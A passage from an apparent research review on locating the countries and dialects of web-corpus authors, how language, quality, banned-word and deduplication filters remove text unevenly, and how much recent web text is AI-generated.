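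Dunn's evidence for the method's accuracy is indirect. He cites earlier research that found a link between the pages under a country's ending and that country's variety of English. In *Mapping Languages*, he also compared the word-frequency rankings of each country's web pages with those of tweets sent from within 50 km of one of 10,000 cities. In six mainly English-speaking countries the correlation averaged 0.69, ranging from 0.51 in Australia to 0.78 in Canada. For English across 98 countries it averaged 0.63. The vocabulary of a country's pages is therefore broadly similar to that of people there, but this is weak evidence about the pages' origin because any two large samples of English share many frequent words. Dunn also found that English was more widely used on countries' web pages than in their tweets, so where English is one language among several, the pages may overstate how much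 of it ordinary people write.

The typical error is foreign text on a local site. Murphy and Stemle warn that the national domains of countries such as New Zealand, Singapore and South Africa contain some British and American English, perhaps because newspapers reprint foreign articles and multinational companies reuse their text. Dunn removes repeated paragraphs, which deals with exact copies but would miss lightly edited ones. *Validating and Exploring Large Geographic Corpora* (2024) also looks for text that is an outlier for its location, using a later version of the corpus. This could remove a reprinted American column from the New Zealand text, but also text by a New Zealander who writes unusually.

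### The server's address

Every page comes from a server with a numerical internet address, and commercial databases list the country where each address is. Looking up the server's address therefore gives a country for almost any page, including .com pages, whose domain ending doesn't indicate one. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) used this method on 175,000 randomly chosen pages in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, the final version of the C4 audit, and found that 51.3% were on servers in the United States.

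The audit also covers four other countries with very large English-speaking populations, and gives each country's page count as a percentage of the American count. These percentages are easy to misread, so the last two columns below convert them into approximate page counts and shares of the whole sample.

| Country | Pages as % of the US number | Pages in the sample | Share of the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
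| United States | 100 | 89,800 | 51.3% |
| India | 3.4 | 3,050 | 1.7% |
| Philippines | 0.1 | 90 | 0.05% |
| Pakistan | 0.06 | 54 | 0.03% |
| Nigeria | 0.03 | 27 | 0.015% |

*Toward Human-Centered AI-Assisted Terminology Work* (2025) reports India's share of C4 as 3.4%, twice the correct figure. It also puts India second after the United States, but the audit ranks India second by number of English speakers and doesn't report which country has the second most pages.

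These shares are tiny given that, according to Dodge and colleagues, each of the four countries has many tens of millions of English speakers. Suppose Nigeria has 50 million, a low figure, and the United States has 300 million. The sample then has one page for every 1.9 million English speakers in Nigeria and one for every 3,300 in the United States, a gap of more than 500 to 1. If India has 100 million, its gap with the United States is about 10 to 1.

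But these gaps have two possible causes, and the method can't separate them. Nigerians may publish fewer web pages per person, and they may keep their pages on servers abroad. A comparison with another corpus suggests that hosting abroad matters. Nigeria's .ng ending accounts for 0.06% of addresses in Common Crawl's March 2025 snapshot, four times Nigeria's share of servers in the C4 sample, even though many Nigerian sites use .com. The two corpora differ in date and language, so the factor of four is only a rough indication.

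Nobody checked the countries the audit assigned against pages with known authors, so the error rate is unknown, but the typical error is towards countries with many data centres. Dodge and colleagues point out that many sites rent space in a data centre elsewhere, and that some companies keep copies of a site around the world and send each visitor to a nearby one. When a site has several copies, the country assigned also depends on where the researcher is. Someone looking up a Kenyan newspaper from Seattle may reach a copy in Oregon, while someone in Nairobi may reach one in Kenya. Common Crawl's crawler works from Virginia, so the server addresses in its records will tend to be American.

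### Places in the text

Pages often mention places, sometimes precisely. In *Quantifying Geospatial in the Common Crawl Corpus*, Ilyankou, Wang and colleagues (2024) estimated how many pages contain map coordinates or a street address. They drew 39,900 pages from each of three snapshots (2019, 2021 and 2024) and used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to look for coordinates and addresses in each page. They then checked by hand every example the model reported.

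Coordinates or an address appeared in 18.7% of pages. Addresses appeared in 16.1%, coordinates in 7.0% and both in 4.3%. English and non-English pages differed little, though coordinates were somewhat more common in English pages (7.5% against 6.0%). One reason may be that the largest source of coordinates is links to Google Maps, which people seldom use in China, Russia or Iran.

The counts seem accurate. In 100 pages where the model reported a place, the researchers found every example it had given, and in 100 pages where it reported none, they found nothing it had missed. Their margin of half a percentage point covers only random error in sampling pages. Finding no misses in 100 pages is still compatible with a miss rate of up to about 3%, which would raise the total from 18.7% to about 21%.

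Many of the places they found would be missing from a corpus for training word vectors, because coordinates mostly sit in links, map code and descriptive tags, which Common Crawl's plain-text files leave out. A researcher who wants to use the coordinates has to go back to the full records.

Geoparsing can place more pages because it also uses the names of towns and countries. In AboutMe, a collection of websites' descriptions of themselves, it placed 63.2% of sites, while country-code domains placed 10.38%. These descriptions are more likely than most pages to give the writer's location.

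On other pages, the place named is usually what the page is about. The hotel site Booking.com is among the 25 websites that supply the most text to C4. A page about a hotel in Accra would give the hotel's street address, but an employee in Amsterdam could have written the description, and guests from Lagos, Leeds and Atlanta could have written the reviews. A news report names the town where something happened, and a shop's page may list branches in six countries. Ilyankou and colleagues counted even obvious placeholders such as "123 Main Street", because they wanted to know how much location data the crawl contains and were not trying to locate anyone. They also note that an address and a pair of coordinates on the same page may refer to different places.

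Assigning pages to a country because they mention places there harms a study of attitudes more than random noise would. Tourists, aid agencies and foreign journalists write much of the English-language web text about Kenya. Vectors trained on pages that mention Kenyan places will therefore partly reflect what outsiders think of Kenya, and a researcher may report this as what Kenyans think. A contact address at the foot of a page is better evidence of its origin than a place name in the body, because the address at least belongs to the publisher.

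### American or British wording

Spelling and phrasing can indicate where a writer learned English, even on a .com page that names no places. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (Nayeem and Rafiei, 2026) introduces DiAlign, a method that scores a text as closer to American or British English. It needs no training and relies on Google Books Ngram, a public database of how often short phrases appear in scanned books, with separate counts for American and British books.

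DiAlign first lists every run of two to five consecutive words in the text. It discards runs that contain the name of a person, place or organisation, so that an article about Manchester doesn't look British merely because of its topic, and runs made up entirely of words like *of* and *the*. For each remaining phrase it looks up the average yearly frequency in American and in British books from 1950 to 2022. It then calculates a score for the phrase:

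- Divide the American frequency by the British one and take the logarithm to base 2. The result is positive for phrases that are more common in American books and negative for those more common in British books.
- Multiply by a weight, which is the difference between the two frequencies divided by their sum. This shrinks the score of phrases that are about equally common in both.
- Multiply by a further 1.5 if the phrase contains a word from a list of 1,813 matched pairs, such as *color* and *colour* or *elevator* and *lift*.

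The text's American share is the sum of the positive scores divided by the sum of all scores, ignoring minus signs. Suppose a text has two usable phrases. *On the team* is three times as common in American books, and *at the weekend* is eight times as common in British ones (both ratios are invented). The first phrase has a logarithm of 1.58 and a weight of (3 − 1)/(3 + 1) = 0.5, so it adds 0.79 to the American side. The second has a logarithm of 3, ignoring the sign, and a weight of (8 − 1)/(8 + 1) = 0.78, so it adds 2.33 to the British side. The American share is 0.79/3.12, or about 25%, so DiAlign classifies the text as British.

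Nayeem and Rafiei tested DiAlign on 1,500 short news passages, half from HuffPost's US news and half from the BBC's coverage of England. It classified 93.18% correctly, and 92.91% when it used only books from 2000 onwards, so older books don't seem to distort the result. This is good for passages averaging about 30 words. However, the labels come from the outlet and nobody checked who wrote each passage, so some of the accuracy may reflect differences in house style between the BBC and HuffPost. The test also contained only text from the two countries that the method can recognise.

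Applied to 10,000 documents from each of six corpora, DiAlign classified 73.67% of C4 as American and 74.04% of RefinedWeb, another cleaned English corpus made from Common Crawl. Each figure has a margin of error of about 0.9 percentage points, so there is no real difference between the two. The figure was 75.13% for Dolma, which supplied the crawl text for the 2025 GloVe vectors. American forms were also more common in simple counts of the matched word pairs. In C4, the American spelling accounted for 75.12% on average and the American vocabulary word for 67.00%. The vocabulary figure is less reliable because words like *lift* and *flat* have other meanings that Americans use too.

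DiAlign classifies text only as American or British, so it must give one of those labels to writing by Indians, Nigerians, Australians and Filipinos. Its figure of 74% American for C4 therefore doesn't mean that Americans wrote that share and Britons the rest. Nayeem and Rafiei explain that schools, courts and newspapers in India and Nigeria largely kept British conventions after independence, so many writers there will count as British. An Indian programmer whose software corrects *colour* to *color* may count as American.

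Distinctively Indian or Nigerian phrases have little effect on the score, because DiAlign discards any phrase that doesn't appear in both the American and the British books. The same rule discards phrases found only in British books, which would otherwise be the strongest evidence of British origin.

In principle the method could compare American with Indian English, given a large enough sample of each. Nayeem and Rafiei suggest collecting the Indian sample from news organisations and institutions, using the .in ending as one signal among several. The result would depend partly on how accurately country-code domains indicate a page's country.

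The study also found an American tilt in language models. Eight of nine tokenizers, the programs that cut text into pieces for a model, split British spellings into more pieces than American ones, usually 3% to 5% more. All nine split British vocabulary into more pieces than American vocabulary, 13% to 19% more. In a second test, all ten models predicted the British version of a sentence less well than an otherwise identical American one, even when both had the same number of pieces. When ten models answered questions in "English", between 66% and 79% of the answers came out as American. Asking for British English lowered the American share. GPT-4o's fell from 79% to 45% on one set of questions, but that of StableLM, which comes from a British company, fell only from 74% to 70%. The American tilt at every stage fits with the training text being the cause, but Nayeem and Rafiei say that proving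 it would require retraining models on rebalanced text.

### One page, four answers

Suppose a travel magazine in Wellington publishes an article by an accountant who has lived in Lagos all her life. She describes a week in Nairobi, gives the street addresses of two guest houses, and writes *colour*, *car park* and *at the weekend*. The magazine's address ends in .co.nz, and it rents a server in Virginia. (The magazine and the accountant are invented.)

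| Method | Answer | What the answer describes | A question it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country-code domain | New Zealand | The publisher | What do New Zealand sites publish? |
| Server address | United States | The machine | Where do the sites in a corpus keep their files? |
| Places in the text | Kenya | The subject | How does a corpus describe Kenya? |
| DiAlign | British English | The writer's conventions | Which spellings and phrases will a model treat as normal? |

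Each of the four answers is correct about something, but none is Nigeria. If the magazine moved to a .co address, the first answer would change to Colombia, and a .com address would give no answer, although the article and its author would be the same.

For a study of attitudes, the country-code domain is usually the best of the four. Most people who write for .co.nz sites probably live in New Zealand, so one contributor from Lagos has little effect on vectors trained on millions of pages. Server addresses are less suitable because their errors mostly go in one direction and don't average out. The country-code domain is still a poor guide to people who publish mainly on other countries' sites or on .com, a group that may include a large share of Nigerians who write in English.

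Requiring two methods to agree makes each placement more reliable but leaves far fewer pages. About 42% of recent pages have a country-code domain, and about 19% contain an address or coordinates. If these features occur independently, only 8% of pages have both, and on some of those the two will indicate different countries. The remaining pages will also be unrepresentative, with many from local businesses and few personal essays.

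### Reporting the result

A statement such as "5% of the placed pages are Indian" means little without the share of all pages that the method could assign to a country. If that share is 40%, the pages identified as Indian make up 2% of the corpus, and the origin of the remaining 60% is unknown. The true Indian share could then be anywhere from 2%, if none of the unplaced pages are Indian, to 62%, if all of them are.

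Checking a random sample of the unplaced pages by hand narrows this range quickly. If a researcher reads 200 of them and finds that 20 have Indian authors, about 10% of the unplaced pages are Indian. These make up 6% of the corpus and bring the estimate to 8%, with a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points. Some of the 200 will contain no clue to the author's country. The researcher should report these as unknown instead of dividing them among countries in proportion to the rest, because authors who leave no clue may come from different places than authors who do.

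Studies should report the error rate separately for each country or variety, since a single accuracy figure doesn't show whether one is mislabelled more often than another. DiAlign's published precision (90.67%) and recall (96.25%) imply that it mislabelled about 4% of the passages from one variety and 10% from the other. Correcting for these errors puts C4's American share at about 74% if the 10% rate applies to British passages, or about 81% if it applies to American ones. Both corrections assume that DiAlign's error rates are the same on web pages as on news.

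A researcher who can't check pages by hand can still describe the unplaced ones by their domain endings, languages and servers. For the fastText English vectors, a researcher could report that country-code endings assign a country to about 31% of pages in the 2017 crawls, before any filtering for English. Nearly nine in ten of the remaining pages end in .com or .net. The error rate for the assigned pages is unknown. Anyone who needs figures for English text alone could filter the May 2017 crawl for English and count the endings again.

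## Identifying authors and whose pages cleaning removes

Addresses, servers, place names and spelling give indirect evidence about an author. Many websites also have an "about" page, where the owners describe themselves and often say where they live. In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) collected these pages from 10.3 million websites to find out who owns the sites in a crawl, and then to test whose pages developers remove when they clean the crawl for training.

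### What "about" pages contain

Lucy and colleagues started with 24 Common Crawl snapshots from 2020 to 2023 and kept only pages that a language identifier scored as probably English. They selected sites that had a page with *about*, *about-me*, *about-us* or *bio* in its URL, which gave them a description of each site's owner. They also took one other page from each site at random as a sample of what the site publishes.

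They treated *about-me* and *bio* pages as belonging to individuals and *about-us* pages to organisations. For plain *about* pages, they trained a classifier that counts pronouns and people's names. On labelled pages, it scored 89% on a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms. They classified 7.7 million sites, about three quarters of the total, as belonging to organisations such as businesses and clubs, and 2.6 million as belonging to individuals.

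To find occupations, they labelled 1,000 sentences by hand and trained a language model to pick out the words people use to describe themselves, such as *teacher* in "I am a teacher" but not *customer* in "I listen to every customer". It found at least one role on 77.7% of the individuals' pages. After *member*, the most common words were *artist*, *director*, *designer* and *photographer*. People who need publicity for their work are probably far more common among site owners than in the general population.

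Each site that geoparsing could place was assigned the country its "about" page mentions most. The reported accuracy of 91.0% measures only how often the page really names that country. In a hand check of 200 pages, 79.5% of the placed sites came from the assigned country or operated there. The second figure is the relevant one for author geography, but with such a small sample it could be off by six or seven points.

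Even so, India and Nigeria have many more sites relative to the US when sites are located by self-description rather than server address. AboutMe has 335,000 Indian sites, 11% of the American number, and 30,000 Nigerian sites, or 1%. The C4 audit, which used server addresses, found 3.4% and 0.03% of the American number. The audit counted pages rather than sites, but the thirtyfold difference for Nigeria is further evidence that many Nigerian sites use foreign servers.

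Lucy and colleagues did not try to infer website owners' race or gender. Owners seldom state either on an "about" page, and guessing would mislabel some of them. The data therefore can't show whether cleaning removes more pages by women or by Black Americans.

Many people who write online are missing from AboutMe because they have no site of their own. They post on forums and social networks, comment under articles, or write for somebody else's site. The method also identifies a site's owner rather than the writer of each page, so it would assign the Lagos accountant's article in the Wellington magazine to New Zealand, the same result as using the magazine's domain.

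### How ten filters treat different sites

Besides language identification, developers usually apply quality filters, which remove pages that look like poor training text. Lucy and colleagues rebuilt four language identifiers and six quality filters from published descriptions, then ran each separately on the sampled pages.

Nine of the ten give each page a score. The exception is a set of rules from Gopher, a DeepMind language model, which discards pages such as those with fewer than 50 words or too much repetition. The last column of the table combines figures from the study's regressions. It gives, in standard deviations, the score of an American site minus that of an Asian site with the same topic, page length and type of owner.

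| Filter | What it looks for | Example of use | American minus Asian score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3-style classifier | Resemblance to Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit | GPT-3 (OpenAI) | −0.06 |
| Reddit-links classifier | Resemblance to pages linked from Reddit | The Pile (an open corpus) | 0.04 |
| Wikipedia-sources classifier | Resemblance to pages that Wikipedia cites | LLaMA (Meta) | −0.03 |
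| Wikipedia classifier | Resemblance to Wikipedia | Part of GPT-3's reference mix | −0.16 |
| Wikipedia perplexity | Word sequences that are common in Wikipedia | CCNet (Facebook's cleaning software) | 0.15 |
| Gopher rules | Length, repetition, symbols, common English words | Gopher, RefinedWeb | No score |
| fastText identifier | English | LLaMA | 0.19 |
| CLD2 | English | The Pile | 0.22 |
| CLD3 | English | Multilingual C4 | 0.22 |
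| langdetect | English | C4 | 0.10 |

All four language identifiers and the perplexity filter give the Asian site a lower score, while three of the four quality classifiers give it a slightly higher one. So with topic held fixed, most of the disadvantage for Asian sites comes from software that classifies text as English or not.

A gap of 0.22 standard deviations is small, but a filter removes only the lowest-scoring pages, so a small difference in average scores can produce a large difference in removal rates. CLD2 scores most pages near the maximum, and the cut-off in this test removed 5.2% of pages. Pages tied to Eastern Asia were 2.4 times as likely to fall below it as pages tied to Northern Europe. Topic explains part of this difference, because 29.2% of the East Asian sites are in one cluster about equipment and production, which the identifiers generally score low.

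Lucy and colleagues read the paragraphs that the identifiers had not recognised as English. Some were English but contained so many names of products, people or places that the identifiers mistook them for another language. Others were in Chinese, Polish or Spanish, on pages that also had English text. Developers usually apply identifiers to whole pages, so the English paragraphs are removed with the rest. This could remove a lot of English text from multilingual countries, because a quarter of the pages in the August 2026 snapshot mix English with another language.

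The size of a country's economy showed no significant relation to its scores. Three filters showed a weak correlation at first, but it disappeared when the researchers left out China, which has a huge economy and very low scores. They used total gross domestic product, which doesn't measure how rich a country's people are, so the result doesn't settle whether filters disadvantage people in poor countries.

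The filters generally removed a larger share of organisations' pages than of individuals', although the researchers had expected the reverse because organisations can pay for editing. The Gopher rules removed 28.3% of organisations' pages and 25.9% of individuals'. Keeping only the tenth of pages that the GPT-3-style classifier scored highest retained 15% of individuals' pages and 8% of organisations'. Organisations' pages tend to be shorter and more repetitive, and many only list products. The main exception was the Wikipedia-sources classifier, which scored individuals slightly lower than organisations on the same topic.

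Topic matters more than region for most of the quality filters. The Gopher rules removed 47% of pages from fashion sites and 19% from law sites, while the rates for world regions ranged from 26% to 31%. The author's occupation also matters. The GPT-3-style classifier put 38% of pages by correspondents in its top tenth and 33% of pages by home inspectors in its bottom tenth. The Wikipedia classifier's bottom tenth contained about a fifth of the pages by people who call themselves *mama* or *momma*. Filtering out those pages would probably make the vectors for words about motherhood depend more on what other people write about mothers.

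Developers apply several of these filters in a row, and the study can't show how their effects combine. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes an open language model, reports that length rules alone removed 40% of the pages. *FineWeb2* (2025) describes a multilingual corpus with the same 50-word minimum for every language, although the same content takes far fewer words in some languages than in others.

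### Banned words and dialect

C4's makers removed every page that contained any word on a public list of obscene and offensive terms. The list was originally used to keep a search engine from suggesting those terms. Dodge and colleagues rebuilt the corpus without this filter to see what it had removed. It had taken out about 30 million of 395 million pages, which was 8% of the pages but 21% of the text, because longer pages are more likely to contain a listed word.

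The removal rate depended heavily on the dialect that a classifier assigned to the page:

| Assigned dialect | Pages removed |
|---|---|
| African American English | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% |
| Other English | 7.2% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% |

Much of what the list removed was harmless. Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 removed pages into 50 groups by vocabulary, and the largely sexual groups held 31% of the pages. Other groups dealt with medicine, law or politics. Of the pages that mention an identity, the list was most likely to remove those that mention a sexual orientation. In a sample of 50 removed pages, 22% of those mentioning *lesbian* and 36% of those mentioning *gay* were neither offensive nor sexual, and some discussed same-sex marriage. A vector for *gay* trained on C4 is therefore learned without many of the pages on which people debate gay rights.

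The dialect figures are less certain than the topic figures. The classifier learned from 60 million tweets with known locations, combined with US census data on race and ethnicity. Its label means that a page resembles tweets from areas where a group lives, so it can't identify the author.

Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, used the same classifier and got a similar removal rate. The list removed 37% of the pages labelled African American English, cutting them from 447,032 to 280,604. Three native speakers with training in linguistics judged a sample. They found features of the dialect in 44.7% of the texts labelled with 50% to 60% confidence, but in only 23.0% of those labelled with more than 90% confidence. Many of the rest were lists of search terms and rappers' names.

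Deas and colleagues quote a song lyric from these pages that includes the words "Catch am, catch am!", which looks like Nigerian Pidgin. The classifier has labels only for American groups, so some of the "African American" text may come from West Africa.

Despite these errors, the list probably removes real African American English at a higher rate. Deas and colleagues used separate software to look for 17 grammatical features, such as leaving out *is* in *he running*, and all of them became rarer after the filtering. But the 42% rate is for pages labeled as African American English, and most of those pages may not be in the dialect.

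Stricter quality filters leave even less of this text. *Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2025) reports that the filtering behind FineWeb-Edu, an English corpus of educational pages, removes about 90% of the data. The classifier labelled 0.03% of pages in the larger FineWeb corpus as African American English, but only 0.0009% of those in FineWeb-Edu.

Developers still use the word list, though not always in the same way. *From Data to Device* (2026) applies its German and English versions to a German corpus, but removes a page only if the share of profane words is too high, so one swear word no longer disqualifies a long article. Other developers block whole sites. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a European model whose training data excludes sites linked to propaganda. This filter removed about 5% of the Russian documents, which is sensible for a chatbot but would distort a study of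 the attitudes in Russian web text.

### A quality filter and school newspapers

The GPT-3-style classifier in the AboutMe tests came from an earlier study, *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, in which Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) examined whether such a filter treats writers from richer and poorer places differently. Web pages don't come with information about the wealth of a writer's area, so the researchers collected 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 US high schools, which can be linked to census data by postcode.

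OpenAI hadn't released its filter, so they rebuilt it from the description in the GPT-3 paper. They trained a classifier on 240 million words of good examples, in equal parts from Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit, and 240 million words of bad examples from Common Crawl. It told them apart with 91.7% accuracy. An article's score is the classifier's estimate of the probability that the article belongs with the good examples.

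Articles scored higher on average if they came from large schools in urban, educated areas with expensive homes. Each effect is modest. Among the 968 schools with full data, one percentage point of extra score went with any of these differences:

- 14 points more of the county's population living in urban areas
- 17 points more adults with a degree
- a doubling of home values
- a quadrupling of the number of students

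The effects add up, however. Suppose one school is in an entirely rural county, with 15% graduates and homes worth $100,000, and another is in an entirely urban one, with 60% graduates, $800,000 homes and four times as many students. The regression predicts a gap of about 14 points between their newspapers. But all the school characteristics together explain only 14% of the variation between newspapers, so plenty of rural papers score well.

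Subject matter had a larger effect than the type of school. Among opinion pieces, an article entirely about Trump and the election scored 35 points higher than one about food, and an article about sport scored 25 points higher than one about food. Using *I*, *we* or *you* lowered the score by 5 points. This matters for a study of attitudes because people often state their own views in the first person.

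The score also had little to do with quality by other measures. Articles from reliable and unreliable news outlets scored about the same. On an English test for foreign students, the essay prompt predicted the filter's score far better than the examiners' grade did.

The schools are all American and use the same website template, so the study can't show how the filter treats English from India or Nigeria. In Lucy and colleagues' regressions, the same filter slightly favoured Asian sites over American ones on the same topic, so a filter that disadvantages rural Americans doesn't necessarily disadvantage foreigners.

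### Removing duplicates

Deleting repeated text can change a corpus even more than filtering for quality, though it seems more neutral. In *Validating and Exploring Large Geographic Corpora*, Dunn cleaned his country-labelled corpus again in three steps and counted what remained after each.

The first step kept only texts on which two language identifiers agreed, and reduced the corpus from 427 to 332 billion words. The second removed repeated passages, which left 219 billion. The third removed texts that looked unusual for their language and country, which left 213 billion. Dunn built a separate model for each country for this step, because a model trained on Wikipedia might treat Swiss German as bad German.

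The second step changed the balance of languages most. Chinese fell from 6.68% of the corpus to 1.16%, and Japanese from 3.88% to 1.53%. The losses are clearly uneven when these shares are converted into word counts.

| Part of the corpus | Before removing duplicates (billion words) | After | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 332 | 219 | 34% |
| Chinese | 22.2 | 2.5 | 89% |
| Japanese | 12.9 | 3.4 | 74% |
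| English | 88.4 | 57.9 | 34% |
| North America, all languages | 36.0 | 27.0 | 25% |
| Oceania, all languages | 0.28 | 0.14 | 51% |
| Southern Africa, all languages | 0.038 | 0.016 | 58% |

The losses of Chinese text were spread over many countries, so Dunn rejects the explanation that pages from one or two countries were full of copies. He concludes that the method doesn't work equally well in every language and leaves the cause open. English as a whole lost an average amount, but the regional figures suggest that losses varied between English-speaking countries. Oceania and Southern Africa had little text to begin with and lost more than half of it.

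It is less clear how much any of this changes the biases a model learns. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) compared language models trained on different mixtures of data and found that their biases were mostly similar, although the effect of filtering varied with the corpus and the type of bias. Developers may not need such heavy filtering. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), a typical set of filters left only 13% of the data, yet the text that such filters remove did surprisingly little harm to language models.

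### Which steps the older vectors went through

Most of these findings concern corpora for language models. The GPT-3 filter dates from 2020 and the Gopher rules from 2021, so neither can have affected the GloVe vectors of 2014 or the fastText vectors of 2017 and 2018. The makers of the fastText vectors don't mention a banned-word list.

The makers of the 157-language set used language identification and removed duplicates, so Lucy and colleagues' findings about those two steps are relevant to fastText. The exact figures don't apply, because Lucy and colleagues tested whole pages, whereas the makers of the set scored each line separately. Scoring by line could keep the English lines on a page that is half Japanese, but it might drop a short English line full of Japanese names. The minimum line length probably also removed many captions and brief comments.

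Removing duplicates removed about the same share of crawl text from that set as from Dunn's corpus. The training text for the Chinese vectors may have shrunk far more than the text for the other languages, as Chinese text did in Dunn's test. Anyone who uses the Chinese vectors to study Chinese attitudes should repeat the duplicate removal on the May 2017 crawl and measure how much text remains.

Of the ten filters in AboutMe, Wikipedia perplexity is the most like the word-frequency filter used for the fastText English set, and it put Asian sites at a disadvantage. Nobody outside Facebook can tell whether the fastText filter did the same, because its reference text is unknown.

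The 2014 GloVe sets' makers documented none of these steps, so the steps can't be tested. *Matched-null testing of word embedding geometry* (2026) used Wikipedia instead because its experiment required retraining vectors on altered text, which the released GloVe files don't allow.

Whether findings about Common Crawl apply to a study also depends on which vector file it used. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) uses fastText vectors trained on Wikipedia, news and an older web corpus, so those findings don't apply to its vectors.

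The banned-word results apply to the 2025 GloVe vectors, since more than a quarter of their text is C4. The crawl pages in Dolma, which supplied the text, were also filtered with rules similar to Gopher's. A researcher who compares the 2014 and 2025 vectors and finds that *gay* has moved can't assume that attitudes changed, since some of the movement may come from the banned-word list.

### Rewriting pages with a model

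By 2026, many developers were also using language models to rewrite web pages before training on them. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) describes such text as a standard part of training. The makers of Nemotron-CC rewrote two trillion tokens of web text. A later version of that corpus was the main source of English web pages for the model in the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026).

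The instructions for rewriting a page determine what survives of the author's wording. Niklaus and colleagues compared twelve sets of instructions, each on about 10.5 billion tokens. The model had to paraphrase a page in the formal English of Wikipedia under one set, write in the original author's voice under another, and turn the page into a table, a list of questions and answers, or a maths problem under others. For each set, they trained a small language model on an equal mix of rewritten and original text and averaged its scores on 12 tests.

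| Training text | Average score |
|---|---|
| Rewritten as maths problems | 15.31 |
| Rewritten as tables | 14.83 |
| Original web pages (DCLM, a filtered corpus) | 13.77 |
| Rewritten in the author's voice | 13.72 |
| Rewritten in the style of Wikipedia | 13.14 |

The two formats with the best test scores keep almost none of the author's sentences. Developers who care about those scores have a reason to choose these formats, and none of the 12 tests measures whether a model preserves a dialect.

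Rewriting is a bigger problem for word vectors than for a model trained only to learn facts, because vectors depend on which words occur together. Suppose a blogger in Lagos writes that the manager is "not on seat", a Nigerian way of saying he is out of the office. A rewriting model may change this to "The manager is unavailable". This keeps the fact but removes *seat* from near *manager*, so the vectors lose a Nigerian use of *seat*. The new wording is also likely to be American, since the models Nayeem and Rafiei tested mostly answered in American English.

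Rewriting sometimes also changes the facts on a page. *RePro*, which presents a rewriting model trained to stay closer to its source, warns that the usual rewrites often depart from the original page's content.

Rewriting can also bring back web pages that failed a quality filter, as *Youtu-VL 2.0* (2026) describes. The subjects their authors wrote about then return to the corpus, but in the model's words. A count of country-code domains would still attribute those pages to India or Kenya, so a corpus could look more linguistically diverse than it is.

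Models are still trained on original text. Niklaus and colleagues got worse results from rewritten text alone than from a mixture of rewritten and original text, and *MobileLLM-R2* (2026) still describes a conventional language filter and a 50-word minimum. Anyone training word vectors to study attitudes can avoid rewritten text by starting from Common Crawl's own files, though a model may have written some of the original pages.

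## Text written by machines, translators and institutions

Common Crawl's files now contain a lot of text that language models wrote or revised. A researcher can correctly identify the owner of such a page and the owner's country but still not know whose word use the page records. Machine translation causes a similar problem, because the wording comes from software and the opinions from the original writer, who may be on another continent. With state media, the country is usually obvious, but the text follows a government's editorial line.

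The available figures for these kinds of text come from different years and count different things, and the kinds overlap, so nobody can add the figures up into one share of the crawl. AI-generated text is the largest kind in recent English snapshots, while translation and state media matter most in small languages.

### Estimating how much text AI writes

In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues estimate that 23.6% of pages in the August 2026 snapshot contained text that a language model had generated or edited. They sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 snapshots, the first from January 2019, and counted only pages with at least 500 characters of main text (about 80 English words). The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between February 2023 and January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

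The estimate includes pages that a person wrote and a model then revised. Those pages have an author who lives in a particular place, but some of the wording is the model's.

Visokay and colleagues tested five detectors, programs that look for statistical patterns typical of model-written text, and used two. Open Pangram, which was trained on labelled examples, scored every page. Binoculars, which measures how predictable a text is to a pair of language models, scored only pages containing English.

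Detectors flag some human writing and miss some AI writing, so the share of flagged pages has to be corrected using the false-positive rate (the share of human-written pages flagged) and the detection rate (the share of AI-written pages flagged). Open Pangram's false-positive rate on English-only pages was 4.5%, measured on snapshots made before 2022, when people wrote nearly everything and almost every flag was therefore a mistake. Its detection rate was 72% on one large test collection of English AI text.

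If a share *p* of pages contains AI text, the detector should flag

flag rate = 0.72 *p* + 0.045 (1 − *p*)

Solving for *p* gives

*p* = (flag rate − 0.045) / (0.72 − 0.045)

Suppose the detector flags 180 of 1,000 pages (an invented figure). Then *p* is 0.135/0.675 = 0.20, so about 200 pages contain AI text. The detector caught 144 of those, missed 56, and wrongly flagged 36 of the 800 human pages. In this example the two kinds of error nearly cancel. If the detector flagged only 4.5% of pages, the corrected share would be zero.

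The full model combines both detectors and estimates error rates by language, page length, address ending and the site's position in the web's network of links. It also allows the detectors' accuracy to change once, after 2021, since newer AI models may be easier or harder to detect. This assumption strongly affects the results, because more flags can mean either more AI text or more false alarms. In every version that allowed this change and let the share of AI text vary over time, the estimated share for August 2026 was between 22.3% and 24.2%. Without the change, it was 27.7%. In a small trial that let the false-positive rate drift between snapshots, it was between 9% and 22%. The published margin of 22.9% to 24.4% is therefore too narrow, although the sharp rise since 2022 is not in much doubt.

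A simpler Pew Research Center study, *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), reports a much lower figure. Open Pangram flagged 10% of the study's sample of 10,000 English pages from July 2026, with no correction for errors. Visokay and colleagues estimate 32.8% for English-only pages. Their minimum page length explains part of the gap. They calculate that the detector would flag roughly 13% to 19% of all English pages if they skipped the step that extracts the main text, which is still more than 10%. The two teams also seem to have set up the detector differently, since it flagged about 1% of .com pages from 2021 in the Pew study and 5.2% of English .com pages from 2019 to 2021 in Visokay and colleagues' study.

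Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI writing in over a third of web pages published since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The share among all pages is lower because old pages stay online for years.

### Where the AI text is

The table gives Visokay and colleagues' estimates for August 2026.

| Pages | Share with AI-generated or AI-edited text |
|---|---|
| Most central sites | 11.6% |
| Least central sites | 27.5% |
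| English only | 32.8% |
| English and another language | 20.2% |
| No English | 17.0% |
| .com | 29.5% |
| .net | 20.4% |
| .org | 14.6% |
| .edu | 6.1% |
| .gov | 5.8% |
| 300 words or more | 30.2% |
| Under 150 words | 15.2% |

The figure for pages without English is the least certain. Only one detector scored them, and it caught 36% of AI text in a multilingual test. Estimates of this share from other versions of the model range from 13.3% to 18.4%, still well below the English share.

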